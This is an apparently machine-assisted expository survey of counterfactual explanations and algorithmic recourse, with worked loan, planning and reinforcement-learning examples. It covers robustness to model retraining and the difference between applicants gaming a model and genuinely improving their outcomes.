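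LunarLander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags, is an example of how a person might use the results. The original policy, which had an average return of 50, started slowly, fell quickly after covering half the distance and landed near the right flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descended at a steady rate and landed slightly further left. With a target of 150, it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. With a target of −50, it landed even further to the right.

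A developer could learn from this that the sudden fall and the drift to the right probably lower the agent's score. The deliberately worse policies also show which habits would do more damage if they got stronger. But Deshmukh and colleagues based these descriptions on example landings they watched on three surfaces. They didn't test how much each habit affected the score, so the steadier descent might account for most of the improvement.

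### When the target is the maximum

Deshmukh and colleagues prove a theorem that connects COUNTERPOL with a popular family of training methods. Trust-region methods improve a policy in small steps, and in each step they keep the new policy close to the previous one so that a bad update can't ruin it. One way to do this is to maximise

J(π) − k × KL(π_i, π),

where π_i is the policy at the start of the step.

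If R* is the highest possible return, no policy can exceed it, so |J(π) − R*| equals R* − J(π). R* is a constant, so minimising this difference is the same as maximising J(π). With a moving reference, COUNTERPOL's objective is then identical to the trust-region objective.

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude from this that trust-region training can be seen as a search for a counterfactual explanation. One could equally conclude that their definition of an explanation is too broad, since it includes the ordinary training of an agent. Nobody would say that training a policy from scratch to its best performance explains the random policy it started from.

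The same argument applies to targets below the maximum. The sign in the gradient formula is the same for every target above the current return, so a policy with a return of 50 gets the same kind of adjustments for a target of 100 as for the maximum. The target only determines when training stops. The policy for a target of 100 is therefore in effect a partly trained version of the best policy. It might still be a useful comparison, but the method does not search for the smallest change that gives a return of 100.

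### How a moving reference loses track of the original

Once the reference policy changes, the KL term limits only how far the policy moves between one reference and the next. It no longer ensures that the total change is small, as it was meant to.

Suppose the loan client's chance of quitting at the rework stage falls from 0.7 to 0.14 in eight equal steps, and the reference moves after each one. The eight divergences add up to 0.09, while the divergence measured directly from the original policy is 0.81. Taking more steps can bring the sum arbitrarily close to zero. The policy could also drift in states that have little effect on the return, and nothing would pull it back to its original behaviour there. After 1,340 moves of the reference, the KL term doesn't show that the CartPole policy is still similar to the one it is meant to explain.

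Deshmukh and colleagues say that the new policies in LunarLander and a walking task look similar to the originals. In the walking task, the original agent knelt on its right leg and strode with the left. With a higher target it became faster and more upright, and with a lower one it knelt more. The similarity suggests that the drift was moderate in these cases, but it doesn't show that the change was minimal.

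This seems fixable. The program could keep the original policy as the reference and lower k until the policy reaches the target, much as Wachter and colleagues raise the weight on the prediction loss. Or it could move the reference to reach the target, then pull the policy back towards the original while the return stays close enough. Either way, it should report the final distance from the original policy. It still might not find the smallest change, because training a network can produce different results. *BXRL* notes that different starting points may lead to different policies with equally small changes.

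### Explaining the new policy

Even a policy very close to the original may be hard for a user to learn from. Adjusting a network's weights usually changes its action probabilities slightly in almost every state, so there is no short list of changes like the one for the loan client. COUNTERPOL gives users a second network to compare with the one they don't understand. As *BXRL* points out, someone has to inspect the difference between the two policies to gain any insight.

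One option is to select which states to examine. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) explains an agent by comparing its policy with a baseline at decision points that a program picks from a large pool of candidate states. For COUNTERPOL, the original policy could be the baseline.

In *Explaining Black Box Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Policies*, Movin, Junior and colleagues (2023) explain an agent by showing the states in which it could have acted differently to achieve an alternative outcome. They express that outcome as a different reward and train a counterfactual policy to find these states. The user can keep thinking about the original agent and look only at the states where its actions would need to change. Two experiments with different uses suggested that people could interpret these explanations. The approach should work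 best when the two outcomes require different actions in only a few states, because a list of differences that covers almost every state is no easier to read than a second policy.

*BXRL* proposes replacing the return with a measure of one behaviour, computed from the policy's action probabilities in a fixed set of situations. For example, an explanation might be that a simulated car would show less collision behaviour if it slowed down instead of speeding up when another vehicle is close ahead. This would be simpler than the original method because the program wouldn't need to run the policy to compute the measure. The paper doesn't test the proposal, and its example measure of collision behaviour uses only six situations, so a network could learn to act differently in those six and still crash in others.

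An explanation has to identify which differences between the original policy and the retrained one allow the retrained one to reach the target. A developer could test an explanation by making only the listed changes to the original policy and running it again. The loan client's explanation automatically passes this test because the new strategy is identical to the old one in every other state. For the lander, the developer could use the original policy for most of the flight and the new one only near the ground. If the average return rises from 50 to nearly 100, the way the craft lands explains most of the improvement. If it stays near 50, the new policy's improvement must come from changes earlier in the flight or from how the two parts work together.

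## When no available action reaches the outcome

For hundreds of the Spotify problems in the previous section, the solver proved that no strategy could meet the limit. A loan applicant can also have no way to qualify. The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank needs her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000. If her employer has frozen her pay and she can save at most $4,000 more, her total can rise from $200,000 to only $220,000.

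Whether someone has no way to get a loan depends on which changes count as feasible, and researchers use "feasible" in at least four senses. It can mean that the rules of the domain permit the change, that the person has control over it, that the resulting profile resembles real cases, or that the person can manage the money or effort it takes. Each change in the table would get the loan approved at some bank, depending on which features the bank counts.

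| Change | Permitted by the rules | In the person's control | Like real cases | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming ten years younger | No | No | Yes | – |
| A $25,000 rise while pay is frozen | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Opening ten credit cards in a month | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selling the car she needs for work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody controls a change that the rules forbid, so a change that passes the second test also passes the first. A change can pass the third test, resemblance to real cases, and still be impossible for the applicant. Many approved customers are ten years younger than she is, but she cannot become younger. The tests also need different information. A description of the features is enough for the first test and past records are enough for the third, but the second depends on what the applicant controls and can afford, which only she can say.

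### A path through real cases

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) apply the third test to the steps leading to a counterfactual as well as to the counterfactual itself. They object that the nearest counterfactual can be an unachievable goal, as when an insurer advises a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. It can also leave out intermediate steps, such as the training a mortgage applicant with few skills may need before they can double their salary. If few real cases resemble the new profile, the classifier is less reliable there, so someone who follows the advice may get a loan and then default.

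FACE treats every past case as a point and connects two points if they are close together and the change from one to the other is allowed. Each connection has the weight

w = −log(p) × d,

where d is the distance between the two cases and p is the estimated density of cases halfway between them. A standard route-finding method, Dijkstra's algorithm, then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a case that the classifier approves with enough confidence and that has enough similar cases around it.

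Suppose a direct step of length 5 crosses a region with a density of 0.01. Its weight is 4.6 × 5 = 23. A detour with two steps of length 4, through regions with a density of 0.2, has a total weight of 1.6 × 8 ≈ 13. FACE chooses the detour, although it is longer.

Personal limits are easy to add. The bank can store one graph for everybody, and if a customer isn't willing to get divorced, the program deletes the connections that would require it. If the remaining connections don't lead to a suitable case, FACE returns nothing. Poyiadzi and colleagues started their experiments with strict settings and relaxed them until an answer appeared. The answers got worse as they relaxed the settings further. An empty result therefore shows only that the data contain no path under those settings.

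A path through dense data isn't evidence that anyone has travelled it, either. The bank may have customers who earn $75,000, $80,000 and $85,000 without any of them having moved from one salary to the next. People from groups that the bank has rarely served also tend to have few neighbours in the data, and therefore few paths, regardless of what they are able to do.

### Asking people what they can change

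*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* deals with the second and fourth senses. It distinguishes hard constraints, which are features a person can't act on at all, from soft constraints, which make some changes harder than others. The applicant can sort the features into those she can and can't change, rank the ones she can change, or give each a difficulty score. The program then minimises

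Σ w_i × (cost of changing feature i),

where the weight w_i grows with the difficulty she reports. If the weights run from 1 to 7 and she ranks four features, a linear scale gives them weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A convex scale might give 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which mainly discourages changes to her last choice.

Earlier studies mostly showed people recommendations and asked for their reactions. Asking people before making recommendations takes less of their time and avoids starting with advice they can't follow, though later feedback can still refine the recommendations.

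To measure the effect of hard constraints, the researchers used simulated loan data with four features that people can change in principle: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. They had no records of real people's constraints, so they drew these at random. They compared a grid search with a trained neural network. The grid search used the true causal equations and accepted a new profile only if it was at least as likely, under the data, as the person's current one. The neural network favoured likely profiles without requiring them.

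| Features each person can change | Grid search: advice works | Grid search: average cost | Network: advice works | Network: profile is likely enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 | 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 0.078 | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 0.077 | 84% | 26% |

When only one feature could change, the grid search found an answer for only about a fifth of people. The network still found one for most people, but it was usually a profile that is rare in the data. Which method is right depends on whether people can actually reach a rare profile. The test for whether a profile is reachable is stricter for people whose current profile is very common, because their new profile must be at least as common.

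The average cost barely changes because it includes only people who got a working recommendation. A bank that monitors only cost could therefore overlook the people who got none.

Soft constraints left fewer people without an answer. When people ranked the four features and the program used linear weights, the grid search still found an answer for 96% of them. It recommended changing the person's least preferred feature in 44% of cases, down from 61% without the weights. But if some people rank a feature last because they can't change it, advice to change it is useless to them. A bank therefore has to ask separately which features people can't change and which they would rather not change.

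The study also simulated differences between groups. Everyone could change exactly two features, and a privileged group was more likely to be able to change income and savings. The researchers assigned race at random, so it had no effect on anyone's finances, then put 90% of white people and 5% of the others in the privileged group. Cost and plausibility then differed by race, and non-white women, who already faced a gender gap, did worst. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed the racial gap. The researchers built this gap into the simulation, so its size can't be used to estimate gaps in real lending.

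The paper assumes that people describe their constraints truthfully, since a false answer only gets them worse advice. But it also proposes that governments or others help people whose constraints leave them no way to reach the outcome. People would then have a reason to exaggerate their constraints, so the assumption could fail.

### Proving that nothing works

The proof for the applicant with frozen pay is short enough for her to check herself. Her salary is at most $75,000. Her balance is at most $29,000, and five times that is $145,000. Her total is therefore at most $220,000, which is below the threshold.

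Farkas's lemma guarantees that a proof of this kind exists for linear conditions. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* uses the lemma to search for the largest box of cases that such proofs cover. The applicant's proof, for instance, also works for anyone who earns up to $75,000, has up to $25,000 in the bank and faces the same limits. Farkas's lemma doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no features, but the paper proves that for many common constraints the program can treat these features as continuous and still get the right answer.

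An auditor who uses this method needs the model but no data about people. The paper applies it to a Pennsylvania tool that scores offenders' risk from 37 features and counts a score below 5 as low risk. Some groups, such as men aged 21 to 25, could never get a low-risk score, even if every feature except age and gender could change, including their whole criminal history. Checking individual records is less reliable. In a test on 155 groups of home equity credit applicants, checking only the training records wrongly suggested for 37% of the groups that everyone in the group had recourse.

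This method works only for linear classifiers. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) can test any model because they list the profiles a person could reach before they run the model. They use an integer program to find the smallest permitted change, add the resulting profile to the list, exclude that change and search again. The list is complete when no changes are left. They then run the model on each listed profile. If any profile is approved, the person has recourse. If none is approved, the person has no recourse, unless the list is incomplete, in which case the test is inconclusive.

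The integer program can handle constraints that link features. For example, a person who gains two years of account history also gets two years older. The program can list unlinked groups of features separately, which saves a lot of work. With three such groups and ten possible combinations in each, it finds 30 combinations, which together make 1,000 profiles.

Kothari and colleagues give a small example with 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model denies loans only to people with a yes for both, of whom 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. These 42 people can't change either feature, so they can never get a loan from this model. Approving everybody would avoid this but lower accuracy from 68% to 60%.

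The analysis of real credit data used only constraints that hold for everyone, such as people not getting younger. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

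These figures are lower limits for the people in the data. Personal constraints can only remove profiles from the list, so someone with no recourse under the general rules has none under their own. Finding recourse under the general rules is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that those rules don't prevent the change.

Simpler methods can miss that a person has no recourse. On the home equity data, an integer program with only basic constraints returned an action for about 99% of people refused by the logistic regression, including most of the 22% who had no achievable action. For people refused by XGBoost, DiCE found no action for 43%, though about half of them had recourse, and recommended something impossible to another 42%. Impossible advice is worse than no answer because an applicant may spend months trying to follow it.

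Whether any action reaches the outcome depends on the limits set for each feature. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* proves this for models that read labelled examples along with each new case. If no feature has a limit, one changeable feature is enough to give everyone recourse. If all features have limits and at least one can't change, some people may have no recourse. A method can therefore miss that someone has no recourse if the limits are too loose, or wrongly report that they have none if the limits are too tight.

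A complete list is impossible when features are continuous, so Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, sample permitted changes at random. If n samples all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of permitted changes work, provided that

n > log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.

But a change that random sampling rarely finds may be easy to find by searching for it directly. Suppose the applicant can save up to $5,010 and nothing else can change. Only the top 0.2% of possible amounts would get her the loan, so a random sample of 299 amounts will miss them more often than not, even though saving the full $5,010 would work.

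Cheon and colleagues also remove one constraint at a time to see which ones prevent approval. For the applicant with frozen pay, lifting either the pay freeze or the limit on her savings would make approval possible. If two constraints each block approval on their own, removing one at a time won't reveal either, so the program would have to try removing pairs.

### Changing the problem instead of the plan

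Planning researchers asked much earlier what would have to be different for a solution to exist. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot in a hall with two locked rooms. The key to each room is inside the other, so the robot can't enter either. An excuse is a change to the initial state that would make a plan possible, such as having one of the keys in the hall.

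They rule out changes that simply fulfil the goal, like putting the robot in the room, and changes that include more than necessary, like moving both keys. They also prefer changes that explain others, so "if the door were unlocked" is a poor excuse because the robot could unlock the door if it had the key. Deciding whether an excuse exists is as hard as planning itself if the number of new objects it may introduce is limited.

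Ten years later, in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) suggested that changing the planner's model of a task could give people explanations to act on, but they knew of no work in planning that did so. Gigante and colleagues have since generalised the idea as "counterfactual scenarios". These scenarios can change the goal and the preconditions of actions as well as the initial state, and the user can require the resulting plans to satisfy a temporal-logic condition.

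In the delivery example, a driver who starts at the coffee shop can't reach the truck at the depot. No delivery plan exists, so a method that modifies an existing plan can't be applied. Changing the driver's starting place to the depot makes the six-action delivery plan possible.

Let P be the original problem, P′ a changed one, ψ the user's condition and Δ(P, P′) the number of single edits that turn P into P′. There are two versions:

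- An existential scenario minimises Δ(P, P′) subject to at least one plan for P′ satisfying ψ.
- A universal scenario minimises Δ(P, P′) subject to P′ having a plan and every plan for P′ satisfying ψ.

The universal version must require that a plan exists. Otherwise an impossible delivery would count as a solution, since it has no plans that could violate the condition.

Suppose the driver now starts at the depot, and the firm wants the truck back there after the deliveries. The existential version requires no change, because one possible plan is to make the deliveries and drive back, but the universal version does require one, because the driver could also stop at the coffee shop. Gigante and colleagues solve this by adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal.

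#### What counts as a small change

The initial state is a list of true-or-false facts, and each edit changes one of them. Moving the driver from the coffee shop to the depot takes two edits, one to remove him from the coffee shop and one to place him at the depot. The second edit alone is enough to put him at the depot, so the smallest change leaves him in both places at once, which is absurd. Gigante and colleagues prevent this by adding plausibility conditions to ψ, while Göbelbecker and colleagues store each object's location as a single value.

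Edits to the goal are harder to interpret. Each edit adds or removes one complete combination of facts that counts as success. With 14 facts about where everything is, requiring the truck to be at the depot removes 2,048 combinations. Most of these could never occur. Removing at most two would be enough, namely those in which the driver and truck end up together at the butchery or the coffee shop. So the firm's one-sentence rule isn't the smallest change under this definition, but people would understand it much more easily.

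#### How hard scenarios are to find

Gigante and colleagues study the complexity of deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of edits.

| What may change | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions of actions | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP |

A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, even if it takes exponential time. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Finding out what to change is therefore no harder, in this sense, than finding out whether a plan exists. For changes to the initial state, this is because the program can try every permitted starting state in turn, reusing the same memory each time.

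For existential changes to preconditions, the method adds a precondition-free copy of each action and looks for the plan that uses these copies the fewest times. This doesn't work for the universal version, which has to consider every plan. The known method for that version guesses a possibly exponential number of edits and then checks the result with a logic solver, which puts the problem in the class NEXP^NP. Nobody has shown whether the problem is that hard. The paper doesn't include a program, and planning can be slow, so these results don't show how long a real delivery firm would have to wait.

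### Who can use the answer

The driver at the coffee shop can't act on advice to start at the depot, but whoever plans tomorrow's shifts can. Similarly, if a proof shows that the applicant has no recourse, she can avoid spending a year trying to qualify. She can instead apply to another bank or contest the decision, and the bank can change its model.

Sometimes choosing a different model is enough to give more people recourse. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the share of refused people with no recourse was 22% for one and 31% for the other. The bank also has an interest in offering recourse, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Without recourse, it would never find out that 15 of the 42 people in Kothari and colleagues' example were good borrowers. For some models, though, having no recourse is desirable.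 A platform that removes fake accounts doesn't want their owners to find a small change that lets the accounts avoid detection.

A bank can also train its model to leave people a way to get approved. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) does this for boosted trees, which add many small decision trees together. The bank sets a limit on effort and the share of refused people who should have an option within it. After adding each tree, the program counts the refused people in the training data for whom it can prove that an action within the limit exists. The next tree gives more weight to recourse if the share is too low and less if it is too high. Before using a model, the bank checks it on new cases and accepts it only if the share is high enough after allowing for sampling error.

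Effort is measured in percentiles and added up over the features. With a budget of 10 points, someone could move from the 50th to the 56th percentile of income and from the 40th to the 44th of savings. On the home equity data with this budget, an ordinary XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate, and a search found an action within the budget for 9% of the people it refused. With CERBO, accuracy was 71.9% and an action was found for 91%. In simulated deployments on six datasets with two budgets each, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of the 12 settings, compared with 2 for an earlier method.

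These guarantees depend on how well effort is measured. In one test on census data, Hossain and colleagues measured effort with an earlier method's smoothed percentiles, under which raising a person's capital gains from 0 to 1 took almost no effort. CERBO then appeared to give nearly everyone recourse, and the researchers excluded the result. The budget is also the same for everyone, so the 91% includes people whose pay is frozen.

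## Whether the advice works when it is followed

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that $5,000 more in her account would get her the loan, and she saves for a year and applies again. The advice can still fail. The bank may have changed its model, her other circumstances may have changed, or she may have saved only $4,900. She may also get the loan and then default, because saving raised her score without making her better able to repay.

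Banks retrain their models as new data come in. Ferrario and Loi call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when a retrained model rejects someone who has made every change the explanation specified. They think it impractical to stop retraining, and suggest that the bank instead use all the explanations it has issued by the time it retrains. Wachter and colleagues proposed a contract under which the applicant gets the loan if she meets the stated terms within a set period. That would make the advice reliable for her and move the risk to the bank. Without such a contract, she needs to exceed the stated terms by a safety margin.

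### What a safety margin costs

While her salary stays at $75,000, the bank's rule comes down to one threshold, a balance of at least $30,000. Suppose retraining could move this threshold by up to $1,000 either way. The worst-case form of robust recourse is

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x_a) = y* for every f in M,

where x_a is her profile after action a and M is the set of models the bank might be using by then. She has to reach $31,000, so she must save $6,000, which is 20% more than before. The probabilistic form requires only that

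P(f(x_a) = y*) ≥ p.

If the new threshold follows a bell curve around $30,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, the margin depends on p as follows.

| Chance of approval | She must save | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000 | None |
| 90% | $6,280 | 26% |
| 95% | $6,640 | 33% |
| 99% | $7,330 | 47% |

The first row is the ordinary counterfactual explanation. It puts her exactly on the threshold, so even a tiny increase defeats it.

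The same table applies if the threshold stays the same and her savings miss their target by a similar random amount. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports that small changes to the recommendations of four standard methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, made them fail up to 50% of the time on average, and 61% at worst. One would expect answers on the boundary to fail about half the time. Xuan and colleagues add that errors build up over a sequence of actions. If each deposit misses its target with a standard deviation of $500, the total of four deposits has a standard deviation of $1,000, so the margin she needs for a 90% chance of success rises from $640 to $1,280.

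Retraining can also change the weights in the bank's rule, which currently gives salary a weight of 1 and balance a weight of 5. ROAR, a method from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), aims to give advice that still works under every model within a chosen distance of the current one. As *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes it, ROAR finds the model within that distance under which the current advice does worst, adjusts the advice slightly to do better under that model, and repeats until the advice stops changing.

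How much the applicant must save depends heavily on how one measures the distance between models. If each weight could fall by 0.5, she would need 0.5 × $75,000 + 4.5 × balance to reach $225,000, which means saving $16,667. If the two reductions can add up to at most 0.5, the worst case is that the salary's weight falls by the full 0.5, and saving $12,500 is enough. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the best possible advice under limits on the total change, for a family of models that includes logistic regression. On real data, this sometimes reduced the change required of the applicant by several orders of magnitude compared with limiting each weight separately.

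*ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that works for every model that fits the data about as well as the best one, and approximates this set with an ellipsoid. This seems better than limiting the set by an arbitrary distance, because it allows large changes only in weights that the data barely determine. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires the average probability of approval across a group of classifiers to reach a minimum. The user can raise that minimum without retraining, and the advice then moves further from the applicant's current profile.

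### Guarantees and actual retraining

A guarantee that advice will still work after the model changes covers only the kind of change it assumes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares methods under several kinds, including retraining and a change of model architecture. One method, APΔS, was built for bounded changes to the model's parameters, and its answers survived 94.1% to 100% of those. Over all kinds of change, the figure was about 95% on two of the datasets, but 83.5% on diabetes data and 58.5% on breast cancer data.

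The certificates of another method, RNCE, cover only small changes in parameters, yet its answers remained valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of the retrained and redesigned models. As the paper notes, this result depends on how the researchers retrained the models, and another procedure could invalidate many of the same answers without contradicting the certificate. Retraining a random forest can change the answer even on the same data, because the trees are built partly at random. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Forel and colleagues therefore give a probability that the advice will still work after such a retraining. A bank could make any of these guarantees more useful by checking its old advice against each new model before switching to it.

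### Delay

The advice can stop working over time even if the model stays the same. Suppose rising rent reduces the applicant's savings by $100 a month. If the bank advises her to add $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the model requires, the advice works for ten months and then fails.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that for any fixed margin, some trend and delay will make it too small. They recommend forecasting the trend instead. The applicant should add $7,400 if she plans to apply in two years. If she plans to apply in six months, $5,600 is enough, which is less than the fixed margin requires. Calculating new advice when she returns doesn't solve the problem, because following it also takes time. Someone who has spent years getting a degree may then hear that she also needs a higher income.

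They also prove that nobody can work out exactly how an action will affect a particular person in the future unless the process involves no chance. Their method therefore makes predictions for groups of similar people. It samples possible futures for the person at the chosen date, finds the one in which the current advice does worst, adjusts the advice, and repeats.

De Toni and colleagues tested it on three datasets to which they added trends, using causal equations learned from the data up to step 50. The table shows how often the advice worked on the loan data.

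| Time step when the person acts | Method that forecasts the trend | Best method that ignores time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 92% |
| 60 | 89% | 65% |
| 70 | 84% | 66% |
| 100 | 72% | 39% |

In this dataset, only income followed a trend. The forecasting method recommended acting on income, while the other methods left it out. But its 72% has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over ten runs, so it must have failed badly in some of them. On criminal justice data, it did worse than the best alternative at step 100 (78% against 87%) because it underestimated the trend. Researchers can rarely get banks' records of people who reapply, so nobody has tested the method on real second applications.

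Beretta counts time as part of the effort an action requires, and warns that advice that ignores time may increase inequality for already disadvantaged groups.

### Gaming and improvement

Instead of saving, the applicant could borrow $5,000 from her brother for a week and put it in her account, which would be much easier. Her total would reach $225,000, and the bank would approve her.

Suppose people in her position repay their loans 40% of the time. A high balance predicts repayment because people who spend less than they earn build up savings. Her brother's money doesn't change what she has left each month, so her chance of repaying is still 40%. If she instead cut her spending by about $420 a month for a year, she would reach the same balance and also have $420 a month available for repayments.

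*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response to the model that causes a better true outcome, and gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome. A counterfactual explanation can't distinguish between them, because both produce the same savings balance. A causal model of the features can predict how a pay rise affects savings, but telling improvement from gaming also requires knowing how savings affect repayment.

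König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore put the true outcome into the constraint:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | x, do(a)) ≥ p.

Here Y = 1 means that the person repays. Only actions that change causes of repayment can satisfy this condition, so the brother's loan is ruled out. As in ordinary causal recourse, the probability can be calculated for the specific person if the full causal equations are known, or averaged over similar people if only the causal graph is known.

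The applicant still wants to know whether she will get the loan. Suppose the bank approves scores above t, and that the average score of people who take the action equals their chance of repaying, p. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people score at most t. If η is the share who get approved, p can't be more than η + (1 − η)t, so

η ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t).

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the bank will approve at least 90% of the people who follow the advice. For the version that uses only the graph, this guarantee holds if the ordinary model is accurate and no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. The individual version needs a new model that also uses the person's old record and the actions they took.

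König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from information such as degrees and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse recommended only that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). On the three datasets where people could game the prediction, almost nobody who followed advice from these two methods became qualified, and other models that fitted the same data equally well were unlikely to accept those who followed it. Improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain experience. Following it took more effort but reliably made people qualified, and switching models hardly affected their chances of acceptance. All these results assume that the causal knowledge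 is correct.

They also point out that a bank commits itself to wrong decisions if it promises to honour advice that only games its model. The contract Wachter and colleagues proposed is therefore much easier for a bank to sign if the advice leads to real improvement.

### When recourse raises the error rate

On the fourth dataset, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, ordinary causal recourse did lead to improvement, but only for about half the people. Following the advice took them to the decision boundary, where the chance of a good outcome is one half.

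*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows how this affects a whole population. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and all of them follow advice that takes them to the boundary. An error is either refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who defaults.

| | Would repay | Would default | Decision | Errors |
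|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10 | 90 | Refuse | 10 |
| Advice improves their chances | 50 | 50 | Approve | 50 |
| Advice only games the model | 10 | 90 | Approve | 90 |

Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the classifier is the best possible before anyone gets advice, recourse that takes people to the decision boundary always raises the error rate, even when it really improves their chances. In one simulated example, the error rate rose from about 0.1 to 0.31 when people really improved and to 0.5 when they gamed the classifier.

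On real data, a second classifier estimated what people's outcomes would have been if they had followed the advice. The error rate usually rose. On census data with Wachter and colleagues' method, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees. Exceptions like the fall for boosted trees may occur because the theorem requires a classifier that is accurate about the people it refuses.

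They conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. This seems right for gaming but too strong for the middle row of the table. A threshold of one half makes sense if a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns. The bank then breaks even on these 100 loans, as it would by refusing everyone, but 50 people get a loan and repay it. The error rate rises because the 90 correct refusals count as successes, although nobody gained from them. Defaulting still seriously harms the other 50 borrowers. Improvement-focused recourse can require a 95% chance of repayment, which would leave only about 5 errors.

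A bank can also protect itself by raising its threshold in advance. If it expects everyone with a balance between $25,000 and $30,000 to borrow $5,000 before applying, it can raise the required balance from $30,000 to $35,000. It then approves exactly the people it would have approved without recourse. Fokkema and colleagues show that when applicants follow the advice only to game the system, nobody gains from this change, and people who already had $30,000 of their own now need to find another $5,000. When the advice leads to improvement, the same people get loans, but some have to become safer borrowers first, so the error rate can fall.

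### When many people follow the same advice

Even if the bank doesn't plan ahead, its next model will learn from people who followed the advice. If thousands of applicants borrow $5,000 for a week to raise their balance, a high balance stops predicting repayment. The retrained model then gives it less weight and refuses many of them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when advice stops working because people follow it. It calls advice performatively valid if the best model fitted to any mixture of old and new applicants still accepts everyone the original model would accept after they act.

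If there are no hidden common causes, the advice can provably fail in only two ways. Both involve features that are effects of the true outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of programming skill. In the first, the advice is to change such a feature. In the second, which is harder to spot, the advice is to change only causes of the outcome, but who receives it depends on an effect.

In the paper's example of the second source, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The model rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom are unqualified. If these applicants get degrees, only 18% become qualified, because they still tend to lack an unobserved trait, autonomy. Once they make up 20% of the data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls from 55% to 43%. With a threshold of one half, the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people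 who already had one.

This second problem disappears if the hidden influences change completely after the person acts. It also disappears if they stay the same and the person's features are as informative about them after the action as before, which is true of many simple models, such as linear ones with added noise. In either case, advice that changes only causes is valid.

In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and on college grades, the researchers made effects easier to change than causes. Counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse both recommended changing the effects. On the grades data, the acceptance rate for people who followed those recommendations fell by nearly 80% when the researchers refitted the model. The rate for improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any experiment.

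### Retraining until the model settles

Banks retrain again and again, so one refit isn't the end of the matter. Avasarala and colleagues analyse the whole process in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026. In their model, a lender gives each person a score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and recommends the action a that maximises

w·(x + Δx) − c(a)/κ.

The action a changes the person's features by Δx, which includes indirect effects such as higher savings after a pay rise, and changes their true score by Δy. If Δy is zero, the action is pure gaming. The cost c(a) grows with the square of the action, and κ is larger when people can change more easily. The lender then refits the weights w to the new features and true scores, people respond to the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

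*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two goals for such a process. A model is stable if retraining on the data it brings about gives the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it brings about.

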